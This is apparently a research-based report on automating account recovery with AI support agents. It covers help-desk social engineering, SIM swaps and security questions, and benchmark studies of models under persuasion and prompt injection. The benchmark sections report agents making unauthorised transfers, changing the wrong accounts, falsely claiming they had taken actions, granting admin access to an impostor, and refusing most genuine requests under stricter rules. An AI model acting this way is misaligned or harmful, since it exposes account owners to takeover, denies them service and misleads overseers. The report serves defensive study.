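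Collecting evidence inside the chat is convenient because the claimant doesn't have to switch apps, and the agent can notice if she has photographed the wrong side of her licence. But an ordinary upload lacks live capture and checks for injected media. It also puts images of passports and faces into chat logs, although NIST requires explicit consent for biometrics and a public policy on deleting them. An image might also contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction. The agent can provide nearly all the convenience by opening the proper capture tool and learning only whether the claimant has finished.

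Deciding whether applicants have proved their identity is the most valuable job to automate and the hardest to justify automating. A language model can handle untidy cases that rigid software rejects, such as a passport in a maiden name accompanied by a marriage certificate. It is also available at night and doesn't get tired. Human examiners make mistakes too, so it would be unfair to reject a model just for being imperfect.

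The company would nonetheless have to show how often its model approves impostors. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no wrongful approvals in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, NIST's limit for face matching, the company would need about 30,000 trials with no wrongful approvals. For the 10% limit on fraudulent documents, 29 such trials would be enough. These results would apply to real attackers only if they were no more persistent than the testers.

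Another advantage of a face-matching program is that it receives only two images, without the claimant's story. A moving account of a family emergency might affect how a language model judges a doubtful photograph if it assesses both together. The model could still help sort the paperwork and pass difficult cases to a trained person. Letting it pause a recovery is also safer than letting it approve one, provided the owner can get a human to review the pause.

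### A specialist verifier in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft sells a recovery service that gives the examination to a specialist. It is part of Entra ID, which manages employees' logins for organisations, and it serves people who have lost every way of logging in. Microsoft describes the process as follows:

1. The employee enters her account name and reports that she cannot log in. Entra checks whether her employer allows this kind of recovery for her account.
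2. Entra sends her to an outside verifier, which checks her government identity document, her face and whether she is physically present.
3. The verifier issues a digitally protected credential, which she stores in Microsoft's Authenticator app.
4. She presents the credential to Entra, which checks that it is authentic and compares its details with her account.
5. Entra gives her a temporary pass, which she uses to register a new passkey or other authenticator.

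According to Microsoft, the available verifiers include Idemia, LexisNexis and Au10tix. A chat agent has no part in this process, though one could direct an employee to the first step. The verifier sends the result to Entra in a form the employee cannot change by arguing.

The weakest point is the link between the document and the account, because Entra compares only the first and last names by default. According to Microsoft, the face check compares the employee with the photograph on her identity document, which shows that the document is hers but not that the account is.

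An outsider who shares an employee's name might therefore pass the check with his own genuine passport. A looser setting makes this more likely, because it accepts "Maria Elena Garcia Lopez" as a match for an account under "Maria Garcia". Microsoft warns that names alone may not be enough for high-risk accounts.

Microsoft recommends that employers add a check against their own records, such as comparing the date of birth on the passport with the one in the personnel file. A security question might ask for the same date, but this check is much better evidence because the date comes from a document that the verifier has examined and matched to the employee's face, so merely knowing the date doesn't help an impostor.

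Employers can also run the service in an evaluation mode, which takes employees through the check without restoring access, to see how many fail before anyone depends on it. Microsoft estimates that 1% to 3% of users need recovery each month, or 100 to 300 people in an organisation of 10,000. If the verifier wrongly rejected 10.5% to 15.8% of them, as the better products did in the study by Fatima and colleagues, about 10 to 47 employees a month would need another way to regain access.

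The service does not eliminate the risk of attackers manipulating support staff, although Microsoft claims it does. Employees whose names fail to match have to follow their employer's normal help desk process, so an attacker who cannot pass the face check can still call the help desk and claim that his name failed to match.

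## Attacks on recovery procedures and human help desks

Attackers were deceiving help desks long before AI agents staffed them. Recovery procedures tend to fail in one of four ways. Sometimes nobody checks the claimant's identity. Sometimes the check relies on weak evidence, such as a fact that a stranger could look up. Staff may also use their discretion to waive a sound check. Or the check may run as designed but send the code to a mailbox or phone number that the attacker already controls.

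### When a mailbox is enough

In *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023), Amft, Krause and colleagues studied what websites do when users lose the second factor of a multi-factor login, such as a phone with a code-generating app. They first read the public help pages of 1,303 sites. About 38% told locked-out users to contact support, and 35% offered backup codes, which correspond to NIST's saved recovery codes. Almost a quarter did not publicly explain their recovery process.

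The researchers then opened free accounts on 71 sites in August and September 2022, turned on the first second factor each site offered, and a week later claimed to have lost it. If a site had no automatic procedure, they wrote to its support staff, saying they had lost a backpack containing their phone and wallet. They kept access to their email but did not use their backup codes. They regained 37 accounts (52%) and lost 30, and four sites never replied.

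Access to the email account was enough for 26 of the 37. Those 26 include all six accounts whose second factor was email, where the researchers had not really lost anything. Email access was enough to get past a different second factor on 20 of the other 65 accounts, or 31%.

Two sites assumed that every account had an owner who supervised other users. They emailed the "owner" to ask for approval, and the message went to the researchers, who approved the request. Three other sites imposed a waiting period of 3 to 14 days and sent warnings in the meantime, but to the same mailbox, where an intruder could have deleted them.

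Some of these recoveries might satisfy NIST's current rules, because the researchers still knew their passwords, and a password plus an emailed code is enough to recover an unproofed AAL2 account. But if the site also resets forgotten passwords by email, an intruder in the mailbox can reset the password and then present it with the emailed code, so both proofs come from the mailbox. An AI support agent that sees only "password correct" and "email confirmed" would miss this, so the software should not count a password that someone has just reset through the same mailbox.

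An impostor might not have recovered all 37 accounts, because the researchers owned them and some sites may have recognised the researchers' network or location. The researchers left out sites that demanded identity documents or a contract at sign-up, which excluded most banks, and removed four sites that declined to take part when told about the study. They chose 16 of the 71 sites by hand for unusual features, though success rates were similar across the sample. According to Amft and colleagues, Gerlitz and colleagues also regained about half of their accounts in another 2023 study.

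The tests are now more than four years old. The researchers wrote at the time that there were no standards or established best practices for recovering from a lost second factor. NIST's 2025 revision contains detailed rules, but most websites do not have to follow them.

### Phone numbers that change hands

A texted code is evidence of identity only while the account owner controls the phone number. In a SIM swap, an attacker persuades a mobile carrier to move the victim's number to a SIM card the attacker holds, and then receives the victim's calls and codes.

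Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton tested how hard SIM swaps were to carry out in *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (2020). They opened ten prepaid accounts at each of five US carriers. In 2019, callers asked the carriers to move the numbers to new SIM cards, using only information an attacker could plausibly obtain. All 30 attempts at AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon succeeded. So did nine of the 20 at TracFone and US Mobile, although the callers there never passed a security check.

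Attempts at the three largest carriers succeeded mostly because the carriers accepted weak evidence, such as details of recent calls or payments, which an outsider can influence. Callers who failed one check could usually try another, so the easiest check determined how secure the account was. At the two smaller carriers, staff moved the number without any valid proof.

The team also examined more than 140 online services that used phone numbers for login or recovery. On 17 of them, a SIM swap alone was enough to take over an account. These services could send the right code to the right number and still let the attacker in, because the attacker now controlled that number.

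T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call records to authenticate customers. In November 2023, the US Federal Communications Commission adopted rules requiring carriers to use secure authentication before moving a number and to notify the customer. T-Mobile also paid $33 million in a SIM-swap lawsuit, according to a headline in SecurityWeek's *Clorox Sues Cognizant for $380 Million Over 2023 Hack*. The 2019 success rates are therefore poor estimates of today's risk, but a company that uses texted codes for account recovery still depends on how well carriers' support staff check their callers.

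### Answers that strangers can guess

Security questions let in some impostors and lock out some account owners. Amft and colleagues report that in a 2009 study by Schechter and colleagues, acquaintances guessed the answer in 17% of attempts, and 20% of users forgot their own answers within six months. If both rates applied to the same question, a correct answer would multiply the odds that the claimant was the owner rather than an acquaintance by only about 4.7 (0.80/0.17).

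*Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues, 2015) analysed hundreds of millions of answers to security questions and millions of account recovery attempts at Google. An attacker could have guessed the favourite food of almost 20% of English-speaking users on the first try. Yet 40% of English-speaking users in the United States could not recall their own answers when they needed them. Codes sent by text message worked for more than 80% of users.

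In a survey for the same study, 37% of participants admitted giving false answers. People often do this to make their answers harder to guess, but many choose the same false answers, which makes them easier to guess. An AI agent that accepted only true answers would reject some of these account owners.

When Amft and colleagues read 1,303 help pages, only 16 sites still listed security questions as a way to recover from a lost second factor. The weakness of relying on what a user knows remained in less obvious forms. The researchers regained ten accounts by supplying facts such as their organisation's name, the date they had opened the account, or their usual login location. One site asked for the date of their last broadcast and which other platforms they had connected, and much of this information could have been public. Several sites restored access even though the researchers could not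 answer every question.

Anyone with access to the mailbox may also be able to find these facts there. A welcome email shows when someone opened an account, and a receipt may show an address. A site that asks for an emailed confirmation and then for the account's creation date could therefore be checking access to the mailbox twice.

A language model could make this problem worse because it can easily write new questions from an account record. It could ask one claimant about a recent holiday photograph and another about a favourite restaurant. The questions would look personal, but nobody would have measured how many strangers could answer them.

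Recovery contacts are an alternative to security questions. Amft and colleagues report that in another 2009 lab study by Schechter and colleagues, 17 of 19 participants successfully recovered their accounts with help from people they trusted. Some participants forgot whom they had chosen, which supports NIST's recommendation that services send yearly reminders.

### Rules that staff set aside

Nine of the 71 sites let Amft and colleagues back into their accounts after explicitly warning that they would not. The researchers had saved backup codes on 39 sites and did not say at first that they had lost them, but only ten of the 71 sites mentioned using the recovery method the researchers had set up. One of those ten waived the requirement when the researchers said they had also lost their backup codes. Four sites restored access immediately without asking for anything.

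When support staff saw that an account was barely used, some decided that letting the researchers in could do little harm, while others told them to open a new account. Either response may be sensible for an empty account, but the answer should not depend on who reads the claimant's email.

Some of this leniency was useful, because the claimants owned the accounts. Ten sites followed strict policies and denied them access. Thirteen more asked for identity documents, bank records or similar proof, which the researchers refused to send. Many sites had never collected such documents at sign-up, so they had nothing to compare them with. An AI agent with no discretion would have treated all these claimants alike, but would also have locked out more real owners.

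Account owners don't know about an unwritten exception, but an attacker may discover it by trying. Someone who picked a site because it promised never to bypass the second factor would get less protection than promised. Amft and colleagues recommend that sites follow their published procedures and tell users during setup what proof they will need later.

Sites may need to establish what their recovery rules are before an AI agent can apply them. Help pages correctly described the available second factors and recovery methods on only nine of the 71 sites. A language model relying on those pages might offer a method that no longer exists or enforce a policy that staff have abandoned.

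### The calls to Clorox's help desk

The best-documented allegations about a human help desk come from a lawsuit that Clorox, the American maker of cleaning products, filed in California against its contractor Cognizant in July 2025. Clorox claims that Cognizant's staff gave hackers access to Clorox's network over the phone on 11 August 2023.

The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack* recounts Clorox's version of the calls. The first caller asked for a new password for an employee's account with Okta, a login service. The help desk worker suggested connecting to the company's private network, but the caller did not have that password either, so the worker reset both passwords. The caller then said the employee's Microsoft second factor was not working, and the worker reset it.

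In two more calls that day, staff reset the Microsoft second factor and the Okta credentials again. They also changed the phone number that received the employee's login codes, which NIST would treat as binding a new authenticator. Insurance Journal's *Lawsuit Says Clorox Hackers Got Passwords Simply by Asking* (2025) quotes a transcript in which a caller has no password and a worker offers to "provide the password to you".

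Clorox says the hackers used this first account to find an employee in IT security, then got resets for that person in two more calls, which gave them privileged access. The company says it discovered the intrusion within three hours but still had to take its systems offline, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand.

Clorox wants $380 million in damages, plus punitive damages. Of the $380 million, $49 million is for repairing the harm and most of the rest is for lost business. Clorox had also reported receiving $100 million from insurers. These figures cover everything that followed the intrusion, so they depend partly on how well Clorox's other defences worked.

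Cognizant makes that point in its defence, saying that Clorox hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services", which it performed reasonably. It blames Clorox's "inept internal cybersecurity system". The statement, as quoted in The Record, does not address what Cognizant's workers said on the calls. In March 2026, a judge dismissed a claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the suit continue (Atkins, 2026, *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing*). The ruling does not establish that Clorox's remaining claims are true.

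If the allegations are accurate, the immediate failure was that nobody checked the callers' identities. The published extracts don't suggest that staff weighed a caller's evidence and decided to make an exception. Clorox had told them to use MyID, a verification and password-reset tool, or to ask for the employee's username and manager's name if MyID was unavailable.

That fallback would have been weak evidence, because many people list their employer and colleagues on professional networking sites, and usernames often follow a pattern. A well-prepared caller might have passed it, and Cognizant could then have said that its staff had followed Clorox's rules. Enforcing the written procedure would have helped most if it had also stopped callers from choosing the fallback by saying that MyID did not work.

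If each worker had an independent 10% chance of forgetting to check a caller, the chance that all five calls would go unchecked would be 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. It is more likely that skipping the check had become normal on that help desk, unless one careless person took most of the calls or the hackers made many failed calls that Clorox has not described.

Clorox says that it updated its guidance in January 2023 and met weekly with Cognizant's team managers, but that Cognizant's staff never sent the required emails telling the employee and the employee's manager about the resets. Software can enforce such rules more reliably than meetings can. A reset tool could require a completed MyID check, send the emails itself and block a second reset on the same day.

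### What Marks and Spencer has confirmed

The 2025 attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer (M&S) is weaker evidence about help desks. In the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), M&S chairman Archie Norman told members of Parliament on 8 July that the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation", posing as a particular person and using that person's details. He said that they did not simply ask someone to change a password, and that the point of entry involved a third party.

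Norman did not say that a help desk reset any credentials. The attackers had personal details, so his description fits a check that relied on weak evidence, but he did not say who accepted those details or what procedure that person was meant to follow. The *Statement on cyber incidents impacting retailers* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, was no more specific. It confirmed in May that the regulator was making enquiries with M&S and another retailer, the Co-op.

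M&S noticed the intrusion on 19 April. It shut down many of its systems to contain the attack and lost about £10 million in profit for each week its online shop was closed. Norman estimated the total lost profit at £300 million before insurance payments and other savings. Clorox and M&S noticed their intruders within days at most, yet both reported large losses. Notifications and monitoring are therefore poor substitutes for checking a claimant before restoring access to a company network.

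The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a UK government agency, responded to the attacks on retailers with advice for other organisations. Business Wales' *Incidents impacting retailers* reproduces the NCSC's recommendation to review how help desks authenticate staff before resetting their passwords, especially staff with extra privileges. NCSC's *Incidents impacting retailers* also advises organisations to use multi-factor login comprehensively and check that access to administrator accounts is legitimate.

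The advice is for companies to review their procedures, but these passages do not specify what proof to require. NIST's rules are more useful for that because they would require an administrator like Tom to match his stored biometric, however convincing he sounded on the phone.

Attackers can also pose as an IT help desk. BBC's *Beware phony IT calls after Co-op and M&S hacks* describes an NCSC warning that criminals were doing this to break into organisations. A fake AI support agent could similarly ask customers for their recovery codes. A company can make the fake easier to spot if its real agent never accepts codes in the chat and sends customers to a separate page to enter them. It would have to tell customers this in advance, because a locked-out person is likely to do whatever support asks.

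### What an AI agent would inherit

Replacing a person with a language model does not in itself remove any of the four kinds of failure. The result depends partly on whether the company gives the model a rule to follow or puts the check in separate software:

| Failure | The rule is in the model's instructions | Separate software enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No check | The model might skip the check | The reset tool refuses to act, unless its code has a bug |
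| Weak evidence | A stranger who knows the answer passes | A stranger who knows the answer passes |
| A check waived by discretion | A claimant can ask the model for an exception | The model cannot make an exception |
| A compromised channel | The attacker receives the code and passes | The attacker receives the code and passes |

Separate software deals with missing and waived checks only if the company offers no easier way to recover an account. If the AI agent refuses an exception but then transfers the claimant to a person who can grant one, an attacker will ask for the transfer.

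A recovery procedure that relies on weak evidence needs better evidence, whether a person or an AI agent checks it. An agent would probably ask for a mother's maiden name more consistently than a tired human worker, but this helps little if the answer is in a breached database. The consistency might even make the procedure look safer to managers, because the logs would show that every claimant had passed the check.

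A compromised channel is hard to notice in a conversation because the claimant enters the correct code, and neither a human nor a language model can tell from the code who read the message. Software can look for a recent SIM change, require a second proof that does not depend on the same mailbox or number, or delay the recovery. An AI agent could help by starting these measures every time, which a busy worker might forget to do.

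### How automation changes the scale

Having to wait for a human help desk slows impostors down, though companies rarely describe it as a security feature. Suppose an impostor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt. He would need about 693 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Making that many ten-minute phone calls one after another would take almost five days without sleep. If an AI agent let him run 100 two-minute chats at once, he could finish in about 14 minutes.

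These numbers are invented, and an attacker could also automate phone calls or recruit helpers. Still, a company that removes the queue needs to replace the protection the queue gave. As with guessed codes, a limit per account is not enough, and the company also has to count failed recoveries across the whole service. Norman similarly said that M&S had 50,000 people working on its systems and that an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them.

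An error by an AI agent can also affect more accounts than an error by one human worker, as the Instagram takeovers showed. Human workers can share a mistake too, as the Clorox allegations suggest, but they are less likely than copies of one model to respond to every request in the same way.

The same uniformity makes flaws faster to fix. A company can switch off a faulty tool within a day, as Meta says it did, but it cannot retrain hundreds of contractors that quickly. It also may not know whether the training worked until someone tests the contractors. An AI agent also leaves a written record of every request, which should make an unusual series of resets easier to find if someone looks for one.

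Responsibility may be as hard to settle as it was between Clorox and Cognizant. A company could buy an AI support agent from one supplier, a language model from another and an identity check from a third. After a takeover, each supplier could say it had provided only a narrow service. The contracts should therefore state who has to enforce the check, who can change it and who watches for failures. This gives at least one company a reason to test the whole process before something goes wrong, although it will not stop an attacker.

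### Comparing people and AI agents

None of these studies tested people and AI agents on the same recovery requests, and their numbers cannot be combined into a human error rate. Amft and colleagues measured how websites treated genuine account owners. The Princeton study came closer to measuring how often staff approve impostors, but it covered only 50 requests at five phone carriers in 2019. The Clorox lawsuit describes calls that succeeded, and nobody has published how many similar calls failed there or at other companies. Lawsuits and news reports are especially poor sources for a success rate because they seldom cover cases where a worker correctly refused an impostor.

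To compare a human help desk with an AI agent fairly, researchers would give both the same accounts, rules and tools. Testers would pose as owners and impostors, and the researchers would randomly assign each request to the help desk or the agent. They would have to report both how many impostors got in and how many owners stayed locked out, because an agent that refused everyone would look perfect if they counted only impostors.

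The test would also have to be large. Suppose human staff wrongly approved 2% of impostors and an AI agent approved 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 impostor requests per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Amft and colleagues sent only one request to each site, partly to avoid wasting the time of support staff who had not agreed to take part.

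Companies are in a better position to do this because they can authorize tests of their own help desks. They could start with recordings of old requests whose outcomes they know. But recordings don't show how a real attacker would answer the AI agent's new questions or change their story after a refusal, so the final test would still need live people trying to get in.

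## How reliably language models enforce identity checks

A company can instruct its AI support agent never to change an account until the customer has proved they own it. In published tests, the better models usually follow rules like this and recognise many attempts at deception, but they still fail often enough to matter on a platform with millions of accounts. Few of these tests involve account recovery, and most were run on models that newer ones have since replaced.

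### Why an instruction is not a guarantee

A language model writes its reply one small piece of text at a time, calculating how probable each possible next piece is given all the text it has received. An instruction about identity checks is part of that text, so it makes a reset without a check less probable but does not rule it out. A deterministic check would block such a reset regardless of the model's output.

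The instruction to check identity also shares the model's context with other text. When Ben asks for help, the context may contain the company's rules, his own messages, a help article and notes from an earlier chat. Developers mark which text comes from the company and train models to give it priority, but this training also cannot guarantee that they will. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) argues that models cannot reliably authenticate instructions, because instructions and data reach them as the same kind of text in the same context. *PolicyGuard* (2026) also assumes that written instructions are not enough, so it has a second model review each action.

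A company can make most models' behaviour more repeatable by setting them to choose the most probable output every time. The check is still not deterministic, because the most probable output depends on the wording of the conversation, which the claimant can keep changing.

### Persuasion and prompt injection

Persuasion gives the model a false reason to act, one that could also fool a human worker. For example, a claimant might say that he has already passed the check, or that a family emergency leaves no time for it.

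Prompt injection gives the model an instruction that falsely appears to come from someone with authority. The instruction may be in the claimant's message or in something the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page. A human worker who found a supposed system command in a customer's email would normally realise that the customer wrote it.

Persuasion and prompt injection can overlap. An impostor who writes that a manager has approved his request is using persuasion, but if he makes the sentence look like a record from the company's approval system, the attack is closer to prompt injection. The two still need different defences, because a filter for planted commands will miss a plausible lie, and resistance to sad stories may not stop a model from following a forged command.

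### One rule: authenticate first

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) tests whether customer service agents follow company policy when a user tries to get around it. Its automated attacker, CRAFT, divides the work among several language models. One finds the relevant parts of the policy, others plan a deceptive story and decide which facts to leave out, and another chats with the agent.

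In 30 simulated retail tasks, the policy required the agent to authenticate customers before taking sensitive actions, and the agent had a tool for doing so. The attack succeeded if the agent took a sensitive action without authenticating the customer. The researchers ran each task four times and also tested a simple user who made the same requests with no strategy.

| Model | Simple user, one try | CRAFT, one try | CRAFT, at least once in four tries |
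|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.7% | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 18.3% | 31.7% | 46.7% |

Qwen failed in 38 of 120 conversations, and all 38 came from 14 of the 30 tasks. If every conversation had carried the same independent risk, Qwen would have failed at least once in about 78% of tasks (1 − 0.683^4). An average failure rate can therefore hide a few requests that nearly always work for an attacker. CRAFT also did not learn from its earlier failures, which a real attacker might do.

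The airline tasks were much harder for the agents. Their rules depended on details a customer could lie about, such as the type of fare or whether the customer had insurance. CRAFT succeeded in 54% to 80% of single tries, depending on the model. Against GPT-4o it succeeded in 70%, compared with 50% for emotional appeals, 47.5% for prompt injection and 42.5% for the simple user, who just asked. A well-known "jailbreak", a prompt meant to free a model from its restrictions, succeeded in 35%.

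A recovery policy with many exceptions may resemble the airline rules more than the retail rules. Requiring authentication first is simple, but if the policy makes an exception when the customer has lost the phone and a manager agrees, an impostor can lie about both conditions.

Nakash and colleagues also tried telling the models that the policy outranked the user's requests, which was not enough. Repeating the relevant parts of the policy before each reply worked best of the instructions they tested, but CRAFT still succeeded in more than 80% of cases when given four tries.

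The retail test is one of the closest to account recovery because it left the identity check to the model, whereas in *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for telephone agents, the account tools refuse access until verification succeeds. But Nakash and colleagues tested only models from 2024, so the failure rates they found are weak evidence about current models.

### When the details do not match

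An agent can also fail to enforce an identity check when it already has evidence against the claimant. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes 93 retail tasks in which a simulated customer gave an email address from the shop's records and a name that clearly didn't match it. The policy required the email, name and postcode to agree before the agent disclosed or changed anything. To pass, the agent had to point out the conflict and protect the customer's data.

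After human review, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest of the nine models, at 73%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 65%, GLM-5.2 62%, GPT-5.1 51%, MiniMax-M3 38% and gpt-oss-120b 12%. An agent also failed if it protected the data without mentioning the mismatch, so not every failure was a leak. Several of these models came out in 2026, but the test did not include the strongest models available.

This task is very close to account recovery, although the evidence it asked for is weaker than NIST would accept.

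Agents can also change the wrong account when the customer is honest. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added a second customer with the same name to a set of 87 customer service conversations. When the added customer came first, each of 13 agents changed the wrong account without comment in 11 to 20 of the 87 conversations (13% to 23%).

A more complete account lookup cut this to at most two conversations for 11 of the agents. Together, the 13 agents still made 86 changes to the wrong account in 1,131 conversations. In 67 of those cases, the agent questioned the account first and then changed it anyway. Adding a sentence to the policy eliminated the wrong changes, but only because the agents stopped making any changes.

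### Social engineering against personal agents

A conversation gives an attacker more opportunities than a single request. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on eight kinds of security problem, including identity spoofing. Attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time without an active user and 41.1% with one. The researchers caution that the two settings differed in several ways, so the conversation alone may not explain the increase.

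*SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested social engineering more directly. It gave 11 models the role of a personal assistant with access to its owner's simulated bank accounts, messages and passwords. Another model, GPT-5.4, played an impostor claiming to be, for example, a parent with a medical emergency. The impostor started with small requests and gradually asked for more. An attack succeeded if the agent made an unauthorised transfer or leaked sensitive information. The models faced 160 tasks in Chinese and 160 in English, except GPT-6, which took only the Chinese ones.

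The standard instructions already said the agent "MUST" verify suspicious requests through independent channels. In the Chinese tasks, the models verified an average of about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and none reached 32%.

He and colleagues then repeated the attacks with prompt injection added. They also tested whether the agents would carry out genuine requests, and whether five extra security rules helped. The table gives some of the Chinese results.

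| Model | Attacks that succeeded by persuasion | Attacks that succeeded with injection added | Genuine requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 16.9% | 42.5% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.1% | 68.8% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 with extra rules | 0.6% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.0% | 15.6% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 52.5% | 48.8% | 5.0% |
| GLM-5 | 61.8% | 56.2% | 0% |
| GLM-5 with extra rules | 36.9% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
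| Qwen3-8B | 84.3% | 86.2% | 0% |

Prompt injection made eight of the 11 models more vulnerable and three less so. Opus may have become more resistant when it detected the planted commands. GPT-6 resisted persuasion only slightly better than GPT-5.4 (27 successful attacks versus 29), but it resisted the combined attack much better (68 versus 110). A company that tests an agent only for prompt injection could therefore badly misjudge how well the agent resists persuasion.

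The results also depended on the language. Persuasion succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 43.1% of English tasks, more than twice the Chinese rate, while Gemini 3.1 did better in English than in Chinese. A company like Meta, which offers its assistant in many languages, would have to test each language.

The extra rules nearly eliminated successful persuasion attacks on GPT-5.4 in Chinese, but 16.3% of persuasion attacks in English still succeeded. The rules lowered the success rate of the combined attack in English only from 72.5% to 70.6%.

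The rules also had a drawback. With them, GPT-5.4 refused 55% of genuine Chinese requests and completed only 27.5%. An agent that handled account recovery this way would block most impostors, but it would also block most account owners. Under the same rules, GLM-5 mainly checked more often. It verified and completed 82.5% of genuine requests, up from 10%, and refused 10%.

Training can improve this trade-off. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on simulated attacks and genuine requests. After training, attackers still persuaded the model 38.8% of the time, down from 84.3%. It completed 87.5% of genuine requests and refused 5%, which made it much more useful than GPT-5.4.

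Agents also claimed actions they had not taken, such as calling the police. Opus made 195 such claims across the 160 Chinese tasks. A support agent could write that it had verified a customer without running any check, so a company auditing its account recoveries should review the record of tool calls as well as the chat.

An agent that checks a request can still be deceived if it asks the wrong people. In one English conversation, a DeepSeek-v4 agent tried all five available ways to confirm a family emergency, but the attacker controlled the replies, and the agent sent $6,550. Account recovery has the same weakness when a recovery code is sent to a mailbox that an attacker can read.

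The personal agents in this study resemble recovery contacts more than help desk agents. They knew the people the attackers were impersonating and had good reasons to help them, whereas a support agent normally deals with strangers and can follow a simpler rule. GPT-6 is the most recent model tested, and newer models have replaced most of the others.

### Who someone is and what they control

A claimant may give his real name and still have no right to the account. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice this kind of gap in online housing scams. The researchers wrote 300 conversations between a renter and a contact, 240 of them scams, and showed them to five models a few messages at a time. The models had to name the problem and choose whether to continue, verify, warn or stop.

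In some scams, the contact lied about who they were or whom they represented. In others, the contact could be a real person but had no control over the property. The remaining scams either lacked enough evidence or sent the renter to an unauthorised payment or application page.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result of any model in these studies. It intervened in 231 of the 240 scams, always before the harmful request, and raised a false alarm in one of the 60 legitimate conversations. It named the problem equally well whether the scammer's language was suspicious or reassuring.

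All nine scams that Claude missed were among the 60 about control of the property. Claude correctly named the problem in only 16 of those 60, compared with 179 of the other 180 scams. GPT-4o intervened in 15 of the same 60 and never named the problem correctly.

If an account recovery agent mistakes a question of account ownership for a false identity, it may ask for a second identity document. An impostor using his own name could provide one and might then gain access to the account.

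A language model can recognise a problem and still fail to act on it. When GPT-4.1-mini read complete conversations, it correctly named the problem in 31 of the 60 scams that used a false identity or authority, but recommended continuing in all 31.

The test was probably easier than a live recovery chat, because the scammers' messages were fixed in advance and could not address the models' doubts, and because the models only gave advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the newest of the five models, and the others were much older or very small.

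### Asking the account under suspicion

Shapira and colleagues studied agents in a less controlled setting. For two weeks, 20 researchers tried to manipulate six agents that had email accounts, long-term memory and access to the chat service Discord. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5.

One researcher emailed two of the Claude agents, pretending to be their owner, Andy. The email said that an impostor had taken over Andy's email and Discord accounts, and it asked the agents to stop obeying the impostor. Both agents recognised a likely manipulation attempt and refused. They then asked for confirmation on Discord and got a reply from the account under suspicion saying that it was still Andy.

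The agents treated this reply as proof, although a thief would have given the same answer. They also took each other's agreement as support, even though both relied on the same account.

The researcher offered a photograph and answers to personal questions as proof. The agents rejected both, reasonably pointing out that he was choosing his own test. But they had no other way to find out who was telling the truth. If his story had been true, they would have kept obeying the thief and ignoring the owner.

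This situation closely resembles a disputed account recovery, which an AI support agent could settle only with evidence from before the dispute, such as a saved recovery code.

In another case, a person changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent, which ran on Kimi K2.5, noticed that the permanent user ID was different and refused to cooperate. The same person then opened a new private chat, where the agent had no record of the first attempt. It accepted the name, deleted its own files and gave the impostor administrative access. A support agent that starts every chat without a record of earlier ones has the same weakness, so the company should store warnings and failed attempts with the account.

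The study also records successful refusals. One agent rejected commands hidden in an image, commands hidden in encoded text, and more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. Another refused to forge an email's sender, no matter how the researcher described the exercise. A third refused to edit bank details in stored emails despite a long argument, although it had already shown the same person emails containing sensitive information.

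These are individual cases from an attempt to find failures. Several people tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded, and the researchers did not record every attack that failed, so the study cannot provide a failure rate for the models. Both models also have newer versions.

### Labels and proven identities

Companies often attach labels such as "verified" or "internal" to the people and software an agent deals with. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied how labels affect a coordinating agent that delegates work to four assistants, one of which has a harmful goal. Some labels showed whether an assistant came from the same model family as the coordinator. With truthful labels, the coordinator obtained the harmful assistant's response in 25.9% of tasks, compared with 74.6% when the researchers reversed the labels. In the examples they describe,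 the mix of models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

With MiniMax-M3 as the coordinator, proving that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three software environments, from 17.6 to 24.1, from 20.6 to 23.4, and only from 16.7 to 16.9. Mao and colleagues think the proof made the labels more credible without making the advice any safer. The result is tentative because it comes from a single model and some other safety measures improved.

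The coordinator judged software assistants rather than customers, so the study is only indirectly relevant to account recovery. Still, an "identity verified" note might make a support agent too willing to believe whatever the claimant says next. This is another reason to record exactly what the claimant has proved. The study used fairly recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3.

### Flaws in live support systems

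Inti De Ceukelaire's work comes closest to real account recovery because he tested companies' own support systems. He is a founding member of Intigriti, a platform through which companies pay researchers for reporting security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes findings that earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends.

Many of the flaws were in the software around the model:

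- Some agents that answered email accepted messages with a forged sender address as coming from the customer.
- One agent required an emailed code before it would change a phone number and limited the number of guesses, but a flaw in how the software compared addresses allowed extra guesses.
- One system confused two email addresses and returned the victim's profile to the attacker.
- An automated phone line allowed repeated guesses at the last four digits of a Social Security number, which have only 10,000 possible values. This was enough to take over an account.

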